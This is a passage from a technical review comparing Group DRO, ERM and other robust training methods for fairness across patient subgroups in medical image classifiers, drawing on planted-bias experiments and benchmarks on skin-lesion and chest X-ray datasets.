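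The estimate of the best achievable loss can be far too high for a small group. Suppose the best achievable loss for type VI skin is 0.20, but a model trained only on type VI images reaches 0.35. A network with a loss of 0.40 on type VI would then appear to have an excess loss of 0.05 instead of 0.20. The method would give type VI too little weight because the dataset has so few images of it.

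## Experiments with deliberately planted biases

A performance gap in real patient data can have several causes, so when a training method narrows the gap, or fails to, the reason is often unclear. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a bias themselves. They pick an incidental feature, select or edit the training images so that the feature correlates with the diagnosis, and test the network on images without that correlation. Because they know which feature is misleading and which images break the correlation, they can check whether a method stops the network from relying on the feature.

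Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built a simple dataset of images, each containing a small red square that a network must classify as dark or bright. In training, 98% of the dark squares had a bright background and 98% of the bright squares had a dark one. The network trained by ERM classified every training image correctly, but it had learned to classify the background and ignored the square almost completely. On test images where all four combinations were equally common, its accuracy was 51.1% overall and 1.8% in the worst group.

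### Choosing the subgroups

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, planted a bias to find out which subgroups a robust method should use. They modelled their experiment on a real case, in which a chest X-ray classifier was more accurate for one sex. Balancing the sexes in the training data had not helped. Later work found that chest drains and ECG wires appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays, and that the classifier used these objects as signs of disease. When researchers balanced the test images for these objects, the accuracy gap disappeared.

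The experiment covers four datasets: handwritten digits, celebrity photographs, online comments and chest X-rays from CheXpert. In the X-rays, the network had to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), the misleading feature was a pacemaker, and the third attribute was the patient's sex. In a training set of 2,000 images, the planted proportions would look like this:

| | Effusion, pacemaker | Effusion, no pacemaker | No effusion, pacemaker | No effusion, no pacemaker |
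|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex A | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| Sex B | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |

In the test set, all eight combinations were equally common. On images with the training proportions, a network that looked only for the pacemaker would be right for 95% of sex A and 80% of sex B, even though it would treat the sexes identically. On the balanced test set, it would be right for half of each. The actual ERM network was 89.8% accurate on held-out images with the planted bias, with a gap of 11.6 percentage points between the sexes, and 65.9% accurate on the balanced test set. A developer who saw the gap between the sexes would probably start by balancing them in the training data.

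Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models, using ERM and four other methods with up to 15 subgroup definitions. The table shows the accuracy for the worse-served group of the third attribute, which is sex in the X-rays. Every figure is an average over the four datasets, and every figure except ERM's is also averaged over Group DRO and resampling.

| Subgroups used in training | Worst-group accuracy | Performance gap |
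|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Random groups | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| Third attribute | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| Third attribute and label | 0.699 | 0.074 |
| Misleading feature | 0.696 | 0.074 |
| Misleading feature and label | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| Misleading feature, label and third attribute | 0.792 | 0.020 |

Grouping by the attribute that showed the disparity did not help. The difference between 0.694 and 0.705 is within the variation between runs, but this grouping lowered AUC in 10 of 16 experiments across all four methods and datasets, which suggests some harm. Grouping by the misleading feature and the label helped a great deal, even though these groups ignore the attribute that showed the disparity. Balancing something other than sex may therefore be the best way to help the worse-served sex.

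Balancing the data by the misleading feature alone, without also using the label, did not help. Equalising the numbers of X-rays with and without a pacemaker still leaves 87.5% of the pacemaker images showing an effusion, so the pacemaker predicts the diagnosis as well as before.

Other changes to the subgroups mattered less. Worst-group accuracy was 0.778 when each useful group was split at random into two, and 0.741, still above ERM, when half of the labels for the useful groups were wrong. This is mildly encouraging for datasets with unreliable skin-type labels, but the errors here were random, while a real annotator's errors may depend on the lighting or the lesion.

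Alloula and colleagues also tried Just Train Twice. On the chest X-rays, its AUC was 0.791 when they chose its settings using groups defined by pacemaker and diagnosis, compared with 0.740 for ERM. When they chose the settings without subgroup labels, its AUC was 0.734. When they also split the groups by sex, its AUC fell to 0.682, perhaps because some of the eight groups were then too small to measure reliably in a dataset of only 3,225 images.

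### Recovering the balanced mix

Alloula and colleagues explain these results by asking how closely each grouping can bring the training data to the balanced test set, given that reweighting leaves the mix within a subgroup unchanged. If $p_j$ is the share of combination $j$ after reweighting, the distance from the balanced mix is

$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8}\,\ln\frac{1/8}{p_j}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when all eight combinations are equally common. The two distributions appear in the opposite order in the paper's formula, but its published values match the order used here. For the original training data, $D$ is 0.527.

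Grouping by sex leaves $D$ at 0.527 because the sexes are already equally common, and giving more weight to either one would only increase $D$. Grouping by pacemaker and diagnosis produces groups of 875, 125, 125 and 875 images. With equal weights, the pacemaker no longer predicts the diagnosis overall, and $D$ falls to 0.113. It doesn't reach 0 because the small groups come mostly from sex B, so the pacemaker matches the diagnosis in 73% of the weighted images of sex A and 36% of those of sex B. Grouping by all three attributes puts each of the eight combinations in its own group, so equal weights bring $D$ to 0.

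Across the datasets, the correlation between this distance and AUC had a strength of 0.73 to 0.97. Most groupings have a distance of either 0.527 or about 0.113, so the correlation mainly reflects the difference between groupings that separate the misleading images from the others and groupings that don't. Alloula and colleagues also cite a bound by which the test error is at most the training error plus $\sqrt{D/2}$. This bound is too loose to predict how well a network will do. For a distance of 0.527, the second term is 0.51, so the bound holds even if the network does no better than guessing.

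The researchers could calculate the distance only because they had constructed both the training and the test mix. A hospital rarely knows how its future patients will differ from the training images, or which object in the image misleads the network. The experiment also covers only spurious correlations, not gaps that arise because a group has few images or wrong labels, or because the disease looks different in that group. The L2 penalty and learning rate were tuned for ERM and kept for every other method, which may have made Group DRO perform worse than it could have.

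### When few images contradict the bias

Delzer and Bender made the problem much harder by using only 800 training images and 200 validation images. Each rare group had eight images for training and two for validation. They planted biases in four datasets, with two rare groups in one version and one in another. For example, the tissue images come from two hospitals whose slides have different tints, and the tint was correlated with the presence of tumour. A fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, has a natural bias. The network must distinguish early-stage follicles from growing ones, which tend to be larger, but size is not a valid criterion. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after Group DRO.

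| Dataset | Rare groups | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 2 | 51.1 → 61.3 | 1.8 → 50.3 |
| Squares | 1 | 68.1 → 77.1 | 12.0 → 58.8 |
| Smiling faces | 2 | 51.3 → 56.3 | 7.3 → 4.8 |
| Smiling faces | 1 | 59.4 → 64.0 | 1.0 → 42.7 |
| Blond hair | 2 | 72.7 → 73.0 | 38.2 → 39.4 |
| Blond hair | 1 | 76.2 → 77.2 | 40.6 → 43.0 |
| Tumour tissue | 2 | 55.3 → 72.6 | 9.2 → 53.9 |
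| Tumour tissue | 1 | 75.4 → 81.0 | 42.1 → 75.6 |
| Follicles | natural bias | 72.5 → 79.2 | 48.1 → 66.7 |

Group DRO raised the average over groups on every dataset, by a median of 5.6 points. Delzer and Bender had expected more from such a prominent method. Group DRO looks better under max-min fairness, as the worst group improved by a median of 33.5 points. Even so, the worst group's accuracy stayed below 60% in seven of the nine cases.

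The setup did not suit Group DRO, because Delzer and Bender applied it to networks already trained with ERM, most of which classified every training image correctly. Training from scratch with strong regularisation might have given better results.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most successful method, with the highest average over groups on six of the nine datasets. It alters images until the network's prediction changes, uses a teacher to check whether the true class has also changed, and adds the images where only the prediction changed to the training set. Bender helped to develop this method. The teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data, so the method had information that Group DRO lacked.

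When a rare group had two validation images, its measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so choosing among many settings was close to random. Group DRO had few settings to choose, which probably explains why its results were fairly steady.

The bandage experiment by Kumar and colleagues in 2023 had more images, but the misleading group, malignant lesions with a bandage, still made up only 100 of the 15,038 training images. Fixed equal weights for the four groups raised accuracy on these lesions from 55.6% to 59.3%, a far smaller gain than with Group DRO. Just Train Twice did no better than ERM, at 55.0%.

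The method failed because malignant lesions with bandages made up less than 3% of its error list, compared with 19% for the rarest group on Waterbirds. Most of the other images on the list were probably hard to diagnose. A melanoma is difficult to tell from a mole even without a bandage, whereas a network can easily tell a waterbird from a landbird once it ignores the background.

### Coloured patches and hidden groups

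Many benign lesions in the ISIC archive have a coloured patch on the skin beside them, while malignant lesions in the standard test do not. Researchers know about this link and can label the patches, so they use it much as they would a planted bias, although nobody planted it. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists 7,420 benign training images with a patch, 9,861 benign images without one and 1,843 malignant images.

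Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, used these images to test GEORGE, a three-step method that looks for groups nobody has labelled.

1. Train a network by ERM.
2. Within each diagnosis, cluster the images by the features that this network computes for them.
3. Train a new network by Group DRO, with the clusters as its subgroups.

The method relies on the ERM network's shortcut. If the network has learned to detect patches, benign images with and without a patch will probably have different features and fall into different clusters. Sohoni and colleagues measured how well the clusters matched the true groups by recall, the share of a true group that lands in the best-matching cluster, and precision, the share of that cluster that belongs to the group. Recall was lower on the skin images because the benign lesions without patches often split into several clusters,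 and Sohoni and colleagues found that this group consisted of two distinct kinds of image. Such a split need not harm Group DRO, since dividing a group further made little difference in Alloula and colleagues' experiments.

In their 2026 comparison, Garg and colleagues report AUC on all test images, on images without patches, and on a subset with diagnoses confirmed under the microscope. They took the scores for ERM, Group DRO and GEORGE from earlier papers. Their own method, neural classification trees, sorts training images into easy and hard branches according to whether the network classified them correctly.

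| Method | All images | Without patches | Confirmed by biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.957 | 0.922 | 0.875 |
| Group DRO | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.875 |
| GEORGE | 0.927 | 0.912 | 0.876 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.892 | 0.862 | 0.827 |
| Last-layer retraining | 0.957 | 0.922 | 0.876 |
| Neural classification trees | 0.959 | 0.924 | 0.880 |

On lesions without patches, Group DRO and ERM perform almost equally well, and GEORGE is slightly worse. Neural classification trees have the highest score in every column, but they lead ERM by no more than 0.005. By contrast, on Waterbirds GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%, about half of the improvement that Group DRO achieved with true group labels.

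The drop in the first column does show that the robust methods changed something. The overall AUC is a weighted average of two comparisons, malignant lesions against benign ones with a patch and malignant lesions against benign ones without. If the test set has the same proportions as the training set, 43% of its benign lesions have a patch. For ERM, the AUC against these lesions must then be about 1.00, since

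$$0.57 \times 0.922 + 0.43 \times 1.00 \approx 0.957.$$

The same calculation gives about 0.95 for Group DRO and GEORGE. ERM seems to use the patch as nearly conclusive evidence that a lesion is harmless, while the other two methods rely on it less.

Whether this is an improvement depends on patients who are missing from the test. The dangerous case would be a melanoma with a patch beside it, but neither the training data nor the standard ISIC test includes any. Relying on the patch therefore does not lower ERM's score, and the test cannot measure the harm it was meant to detect. When Kumar and colleagues added bandages to malignant images, Group DRO clearly outperformed ERM.

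### Trap sets for skin lesions

In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022), Bissoto, Barata and colleagues used a harsher design called a trap set. They considered seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. Without editing any images, they divided the ISIC 2019 collection so that the links between artefacts and melanoma were strong in training and, for five of the seven, reversed in testing. At the highest level of bias, the correlation between rulers and melanoma was 0.35 in the training set and −0.34 in the test set. With a random split, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.16, so the trap set exaggerates an existing link.

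Bissoto and colleagues ran Group DRO with a separate group for each combination of artefacts and diagnosis, up to 256 groups. At the highest level of bias, Group DRO had an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.58 for ERM. At low levels of bias, it did worse than ERM. Their approach reached 0.77 when they used information from the test set to choose the settings, which again suggests that performance depends heavily on model selection.

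They also tried a much simpler remedy that required no retraining. In each test image, they replaced everything outside the lesion with random noise and enlarged the lesion to fill the frame. This alone raised ERM from 0.58 to more than 0.72, a larger improvement than Group DRO had produced. Combining it with Group DRO gave 0.74. The ERM network had evidently learned useful features of the lesion, even though it relied on the artefacts when they were visible. This agrees with the evidence from last-layer retraining on birds and celebrity faces.

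Performance on images from other collections improved only where the artefacts resembled those in training. The networks had apparently learned to ignore those artefacts without getting better at recognising melanoma.

### From planted to natural biases

Besides the planted bandages, Kumar and colleagues tested the same methods on a natural bias in Fitzpatrick17k, where a smaller share of lesions are malignant in images of dark skin than in images of lighter skin. They divided the dataset into 18 subgroups by skin type and three kinds of diagnosis. Group DRO helped far less with this bias than with the bandages. The lowest subgroup AUC rose from 0.617 to 0.640, which is within the variation between runs, and the average AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.80.

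With the size adjustment, Group DRO raised the AUC for malignancy on skin types V and VI from 0.81 to 0.88, but the AUC for conditions that are not growths fell from 0.86 to 0.79 on the same skin types. The uneven mix of diagnoses was not expected to harm the subgroup with the lowest AUC, so that subgroup's low AUC probably had another cause.

The two experiments differ partly in the strength of the link. In the X-rays of Alloula and colleagues, a pacemaker raised the probability of an effusion from 12.5% to 87.5%. In Fitzpatrick17k, 15.4% of the images of type I skin are malignant, compared with 9.6% for type VI. Skin type alone is a weak predictor of the diagnosis, so ERM gains less from relying on it, and removing that reliance brings less benefit.

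Skin tone also differs from a pacemaker or a patch because it changes how the disease looks. An effusion looks much the same with or without a pacemaker nearby, and masking the skin around a lesion removes a ruler from the image, but neither masking nor balancing makes redness easier to see on dark skin. If the training data contain too few examples of a cancer on dark skin, equal weights do not add more.

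Experiments with planted biases also use a test set on which models score better by ignoring the planted feature. In real images, some features carry useful information. Older patients do have more skin cancer, so a network that ignored every sign of age could make worse diagnoses. The results of Bissoto and colleagues at low levels of bias raise the same difficulty, because they suspect that ERM led there partly by using artefacts that also predicted the diagnosis in the test set. If so, ERM would keep that lead only at clinics where doctors use rulers and ink as they did in the test images.

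Robust training may still be able to correct a natural bias. In the follicle images of Delzer and Bender, 87% of the small follicles are at an early stage and 75% of the large ones are growing. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by almost 19 points, although the test set had only about 150 images. The link between size and stage was strong, the researchers knew its cause, and the smallest group had 93 training images. For most performance gaps between skin types, nobody has yet established a single cause like this.

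## Benchmarks that compare many methods on many datasets

The experiments described so far mostly tested a few methods on a few datasets, often in a setting designed to expose one bias. A new method can look better than it is if its inventors tune it more carefully than they tune ERM, or happen to choose datasets that suit it. A benchmark guards against both problems by running many methods on many datasets under the same rules.

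### Eleven methods on ten medical datasets

In 2022, Zong and colleagues trained over 7,000 models to compare ERM with ten other methods. Their datasets included chest X-rays, photographs of the retina, CT and MRI scans, and the skin datasets HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k. Every method used the same small network, ResNet-18, and was tuned with 20 runs for each combination of dataset and patient attribute. The scores are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

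Each method had 20 tuning runs, but the comparison is still not entirely even. ERM had only the learning rate to tune, while Group DRO had three settings, so the runs explored Group DRO's options less thoroughly. ERM also had an advantage it usually lacks, because training stopped when the worst-group validation AUC stopped improving. Computing that AUC requires subgroup labels, which ERM's objective does not use.

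The most successful method was SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely), which needs no subgroup labels for its own calculations. It trains a network in the usual way, but its final parameters are the average of the parameters after every update from $t_s$ to $t_e$:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{t_e - t_s + 1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_t.$$

The validation loss determines when the parameter averaging starts and ends, so that it stops before the network overfits. Late in training, the parameters move around within a region of low loss. Their average tends to lie near the middle of that region, where small changes in the parameters barely raise the loss. The loss on new patients depends on the parameters slightly differently from the loss on the training images, and this difference matters less when the parameters lie in a wide, flat region.

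The table gives the overall AUC, the worst-group AUC and the AUC gap on the skin datasets.

| Method | HAM10000, sex | HAM10000, age | Fitzpatrick17k, skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.852 / 0.831 / 0.033 | 0.900 / 0.775 / 0.147 | 0.915 / 0.907 / 0.037 |
| Resampling | 0.869 / 0.850 / 0.031 | 0.901 / 0.827 / 0.097 | 0.900 / 0.883 / 0.062 |
| Group DRO | 0.870 / 0.859 / 0.018 | 0.893 / 0.800 / 0.130 | 0.920 / 0.900 / 0.057 |
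| SWAD | 0.914 / 0.911 / 0.004 | 0.896 / 0.867 / 0.057 | 0.933 / 0.909 / 0.068 |

Group DRO had a higher worst-group AUC than ERM for both attributes in HAM10000. Its worst-group AUC was slightly lower than ERM's for skin type in Fitzpatrick17k, although a typical test set there has only about six malignant images of type VI. SWAD had the highest worst-group AUC in all three columns. On Fitzpatrick17k it also had the largest gap, because it helped the best-served skin type more than the worst-served one. On that dataset, SWAD is therefore the fairest of these four methods by max-min fairness and the least fair by parity.

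The ERM scores also show how much results can vary for reasons unrelated to the training objective. ERM's objective does not use age or sex, so its overall AUC on HAM10000 should be similar whichever attribute is being studied, but it was 0.852 in the runs for sex and 0.900 in the runs for age. Choosing settings by performance on different subgroups could explain part of the difference, but it was just as large when Zong and colleagues chose them by overall performance. Group DRO's lead over ERM in worst-group AUC was smaller than this difference, at 0.028 for sex and 0.025 for age.

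### Ranking the methods

Zong and colleagues ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 11 on each combination of dataset and attribute, then averaged the ranks. The last column comes from their external tests.

| Method | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC | AUC gap | Worst-group AUC, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 4.63 | 5.12 | 5.64 | 3.88 |
| Resampling | 5.52 | 6.13 | 7.49 | 5.50 |
| Group DRO | 6.32 | 5.69 | 5.20 | 8.25 |
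| SWAD | 2.80 | 2.79 | 6.41 | 1.75 |

A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks of all the methods differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, a Nemenyi test compares each pair of methods. With $k$ methods and $N$ combinations, two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than

$$q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where $q$ is about 3.22 for 11 methods at the 5% level. The in-distribution results cover 18 combinations, so the difference has to be about 3.6 places. No method beat ERM by that much on any of the three metrics.

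To beat ERM significantly on worst-group AUC in this test, a method would need an average rank of about 1.6, which means coming first or second in almost every combination. SWAD had a higher worst-group AUC than ERM in 14 of the 18 combinations, but the difference was still not significant. The lack of a significant winner is therefore weak evidence that none of the methods helps.

The evidence against Group DRO is more direct, because its average rank was worse than ERM's. Its worst-group AUC was higher than ERM's in 8 combinations and lower in 10, including five of the six chest X-ray combinations, which have by far the most images. Group DRO had the best average rank of all 11 methods for the gap between subgroups. But it ranked below ERM on overall AUC, so it probably narrowed the gap partly by doing worse for the best-served subgroups.

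The external tests used two chest X-ray collections and two sets of brain MRI scans, but no skin images. Group DRO ranked last of the 11 methods on worst-group AUC. It scored below ERM in all six X-ray comparisons, with gaps ranging from less than 0.001 to 0.06.

### Large gains from balancing the diagnoses

*Change is Hard* reports a much more favourable result for Group DRO on one of the same X-ray collections. In 2023, Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and patient records, none of them from dermatology. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method, then ran the best combination with three different seeds.

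Their main comparison assumes that nobody recorded the patients' attributes in either the training or the validation data. Group DRO and resampling then have only the diagnosis to work with, so each diagnosis becomes a group. The test still measures accuracy for the worst combination of race, sex and diagnosis. These are the worst-group accuracies in per cent:

| Method | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | Average over 12 datasets |
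|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 41.7 | 68.6 | 59.9 |
| Resampling by class | 74.3 | 67.5 | 64.3 |
| Group DRO | 74.7 | 67.4 | 64.5 |
| CVaR DRO | 50.2 | 68.0 | 57.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 60.4 | 64.9 | 60.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | 75.8 | 67.1 | 66.2 |

CheXpert alone accounts for more than half of Group DRO's average lead over ERM. The task on both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR is to decide whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, but the larger class contains about 90% of the images in CheXpert and about 60% in MIMIC-CXR. Balancing the classes therefore has a much larger effect on CheXpert, and resampling by class balances them as well as Group DRO does.

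Much of this gain could come from moving the threshold. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show nothing abnormal, and an ERM network correctly clears 45 of those 100 and recognises 850 of the 900 abnormal ones. A network trained on balanced classes might clear 80 of the normal X-rays but recognise only 720 of the abnormal ones. Accuracy in the worse class rises from 45% to 80%, but the number of ill patients wrongly cleared rises from 50 to 180. Lowering the ERM network's threshold for clearing a patient could have much the same effect without retraining.

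This would explain why the two benchmarks seem to disagree. AUC does not depend on the threshold. Zong and colleagues found that Group DRO had a lower worst-group AUC than ERM on CheXpert, for both race and sex. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest share of correct predictions among those made for any one class. In the example, the share of cleared patients who are healthy falls from 47% to 31%. The trade-off can still be worth making in skin cancer detection, where the rare class is usually cancer.

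Recorded attributes helped Group DRO on MIMIC-CXR. With groups defined by combinations of race, sex and diagnosis, it raised worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 74.4%, but average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9% and AUC from 0.852 to 0.837. Resampling by the same groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.9% with almost no loss of AUC. Yang and colleagues chose the settings in this experiment by worst-group accuracy on the test images, so the scores show the best each method could achieve rather than what a developer should expect.

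### Which shifts the methods can correct

Yang and colleagues also sorted the datasets by their main kind of shift. They found that the methods gave consistent gains over ERM under spurious correlation and class imbalance, little improvement under attribute imbalance, and none under attribute generalisation, where the test set includes groups absent from training.

To find out why, they divided the network into its features and its last layer and balanced the training of each part separately. The table gives the improvement in worst-group accuracy over ERM.

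| Part balanced | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

ERM learned good enough features under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but the last layer weighted them poorly. Under attribute imbalance, the features needed to improve, and balancing helped only slightly. The methods therefore helped least with attribute imbalance and attribute generalisation, and the shortage of type VI skin in Fitzpatrick17k creates both of these shifts.

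Better pretraining is another way to improve the features. Yang and colleagues compared vision transformers, a kind of image network, pretrained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, 14 million labelled photographs or 3.6 billion Instagram images with hashtags. When the attributes were known, ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 51.2% with the smallest dataset to 69.9% with the second and 82.7% with the largest. On CheXpert it rose only from 40.4% to 47.5% and 48.7%, perhaps because features learned from everyday photographs are less useful for X-rays than for birds.

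### Choosing among training runs

Model selection alone can produce a gain that a paper then credits to its new objective. Suppose ERM and Group DRO each produce two checkpoints, which are saved copies of the network from different points in training:

| Checkpoint | Average AUC | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, early | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| ERM, late | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Group DRO, early | 0.87 | 0.83 |
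| Group DRO, late | 0.89 | 0.78 |

A study that chooses the ERM checkpoint by average AUC and the Group DRO checkpoint by worst-group AUC would report an improvement from 0.77 to 0.83. If it used either rule for both methods, the improvement would be only 0.01. The other 0.05 comes from choosing an earlier checkpoint, which would have helped ERM just as much.

Comparisons between methods can mislead when their checkpoints are chosen by different rules. Zong and colleagues checked the model selection rules in 17 earlier papers on fairness and related problems. Five did not state a rule, and one reported the best test result for each metric separately. *No Subclass Left Behind* reports that GEORGE's worst-group accuracy is over 22 points higher than that of ERM with a checkpoint chosen by average accuracy. Because better checkpoints could explain part of this lead, the paper also compares the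 two methods under the same selection rule.

Zong and colleagues measured the effect for ERM by applying three rules to the same set of tuning runs.

- *Overall selection* takes the run with the best performance over all patients.
- *Minimax Pareto selection* first discards any run that another run matches or beats for every subgroup and beats for at least one. From the rest, it takes the run with the highest worst-group AUC.
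- *Distance to optimal* imagines an ideal model that equals the best AUC any run achieved for each subgroup, and takes the run closest to it.

On worst-group AUC, minimax Pareto selection had an average rank of 1.49 out of 3, compared with 2.53 for overall selection, a statistically significant difference. Its overall AUC was not significantly worse. The median improvement in worst-group AUC across the 18 combinations was small, at about 0.005. On the skin data, worst-group AUC rose from 0.768 to 0.775 for age but fell slightly for sex and skin type.

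The effect can be much larger for accuracy. On CheXpert, Yang and colleagues found that choosing checkpoints by overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 30.9 points below the best available. A network can score well overall on this dataset by favouring the larger class. The gap was only 0.4 points when checkpoints were chosen by accuracy on the worse-performing class. Across the 12 datasets, the gap was 2.4 points with this criterion and 10.2 points with overall accuracy.

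That rule needs no subgroup labels, so developers can use it on dermoscopic images without recorded skin types. It would rule out networks that miss most cancers, but it would not reveal a problem confined to dark skin.

Subgroup labels may still matter for validation even when a method does not use them in training. Liu and colleagues found that CVaR DRO and Just Train Twice both had far lower worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA when tuned for average accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy. They did not try tuning for worst-class accuracy, but the results of Yang and colleagues suggest that this would recover much of the loss.

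### Patient records

In 2022, Pfohl and colleagues tested similar methods on hospital records. They used records of 212,140 patients from Stanford to predict death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days, and two intensive care databases to predict death in hospital. They defined subgroups by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity.

The Stanford model for predicting deaths had an AUC of 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 44 but 0.73 for those under 30 and those aged 75 or over. Pfohl and colleagues compared ERM on all patients against a separate model for each subgroup, balanced sampling, selection by worst-group performance and five versions of DRO.

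With few exceptions, none of these improved on ordinary ERM for any subgroup. The exceptions were mostly in calibration (how closely predicted risks match observed rates). Balanced sampling, for example, improved calibration for Black patients. Selecting models by worst-group AUC raised the overall AUC by about 0.007 but not the worst-group AUC. When subgroups were defined by age, DRO often lowered the AUC, particularly for younger patients. The variants of ERM typically did better than DRO and needed less tuning.

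Pfohl and colleagues may have limited DRO's performance by keeping the learning rate, network size and amount of dropout that had suited ERM, although they did tune DRO's step size, sampling and stopping rule. Sagawa and colleagues had found that Group DRO can need much stronger regularisation.

They also point out that robust methods might help more when datasets are small or subgroups are very uneven, as is usual in dermatology. They advise collecting more data from the badly served subgroups, or recording additional information that makes the outcome easier to predict.

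### A 2026 benchmark with two skin datasets

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) introduce the newest of these benchmarks, NH-Fair, in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. It covers seven image datasets, including HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k. Tan, Hu and Zhang put more effort into tuning ERM than the earlier benchmarks did, searching for the best settings separately for each method and dataset. These settings included the optimiser (the rule that turns the loss into parameter updates). The search took over 10,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

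The choice of optimiser and pretrained network consistently affected both accuracy and fairness, while network depth and batch size mattered less. The best optimiser also varied by dataset, so a study that uses only one could accidentally favour one method.

The table again gives overall AUC, worst-group AUC and the gap. RandAugment applies random changes, such as rotations and shifts in colour, to the training images. Bias mimicking is a sampling scheme that gives each diagnosis the same mix of subgroups.

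| Method | HAM10000, age | Fitzpatrick17k, light or dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.884 / 0.847 / 0.041 | 0.897 / 0.884 / 0.029 |
| Resampling | 0.878 / 0.848 / 0.035 | 0.908 / 0.890 / 0.036 |
| Group DRO | 0.877 / 0.840 / 0.050 | 0.907 / 0.901 / 0.019 |
| RandAugment | 0.891 / 0.847 / 0.050 | 0.913 / 0.902 / 0.025 |
| Bias mimicking | 0.895 / 0.865 / 0.030 | 0.910 / 0.899 / 0.023 |

Group DRO did better than ERM in all three respects on Fitzpatrick17k, but worse in all three on HAM10000. The skin-type result is weaker evidence about very dark skin than the group labels suggest. The light group makes up 48% of the images, which matches the share of types I and II together, so the dark group must be mostly types III and IV, with types V and VI making up only about a quarter of it.

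Model selection also affects these scores. Tan and colleagues chose the ERM run by its distance to optimal. For each of the other methods, they chose the run with the smallest gap between groups among those that beat this ERM run for both groups. If there were none, they looked for runs that improved the worse-served group at the other's expense. This rule favours a small gap, so it can exclude a run with a higher worst-group AUC.

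By Tan and colleagues' count, Group DRO was better than ERM for both groups on the test images of one of the seven datasets and worse for both on five. RandAugment was the most reliable method, with no loss for either group on any dataset. But on HAM10000 it improved results only for the better-served age group, and the worst-group AUC stayed at 0.847. Tan and colleagues recommend trying augmentation before specialised fairness methods, which is sensible because it adds little computation and needs no subgroup labels.

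They also found that many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds but were less successful on datasets with demographic groups. They therefore advise against relying on Waterbirds to evaluate fairness.

The AUC gap is a poor measure on its own because a model can have a small gap and still perform poorly overall. CLIP, a 2021 model trained on images and their captions, can classify skin lesions without any dermatology training. On HAM10000, a version with a fairness correction had an AUC gap of 0.022, about half of ERM's, but its overall AUC was 0.525, barely better than chance.

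### Do averages hide methods that work?

One defence of robust training is that benchmarks mix different biases. A method that corrects one of them might do well on a few datasets and badly on the rest, leaving an unremarkable average. Zong and colleagues also make this point. They list label noise, class imbalance and uneven subgroup sizes as possible sources of bias in Fitzpatrick17k, while resampling addresses only the uneven sizes. They suggest that SWAD may have ranked first because it does not assume any particular bias.

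In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove that methods that try to remove subgroup information from a network's features have fundamental limits when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Under a distribution shift, whether these methods are valid depends on what caused the bias in the dataset. Jones and colleagues use this to explain apparent contradictions between earlier studies, and call for a closer analysis of the biases in each dataset. They did not study DRO, but its results also depend on the kind of bias.

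The breakdown by Yang and colleagues supports the reply. Balancing the last layer gained 11.9 points under class imbalance and nothing under attribute imbalance, a difference that a single average would have hidden. A developer who knows that the problem is a spurious correlation or a rare diagnosis has good reason to try a method that targets it, regardless of the method's average rank.

An average can hide a real benefit on a particular dataset, but that benefit should reappear when another team tests the same dataset. This happened on CheXpert, where Gourabathina and colleagues also found a large gain in worst-group accuracy in 2026. On the skin datasets, the effect reversed. For age in HAM10000, Group DRO's worst-group AUC was 0.025 above ERM's in the 2022 benchmark and 0.007 below it in the 2026 one. For skin type in Fitzpatrick17k, it was 0.007 below ERM's in 2022 and 0.017 above it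 in 2026. The two benchmarks differ in how they tune and select models, and Tan and colleagues merged the skin types into two groups. If those choices are enough to reverse the result, the choice between ERM and Group DRO probably matters less on these datasets than how carefully the developer tunes and selects the model.

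## Studies that use Group DRO as a baseline or starting point

Most recent comparisons of Group DRO with ERM come from papers that propose a third method and use these two as baselines. Researchers want their own method to perform best and usually tune it more carefully than the baselines, so better results for the new method are weak evidence that it is better. These papers are more useful for comparing Group DRO with ERM, because the researchers gain little from either baseline beating the other.

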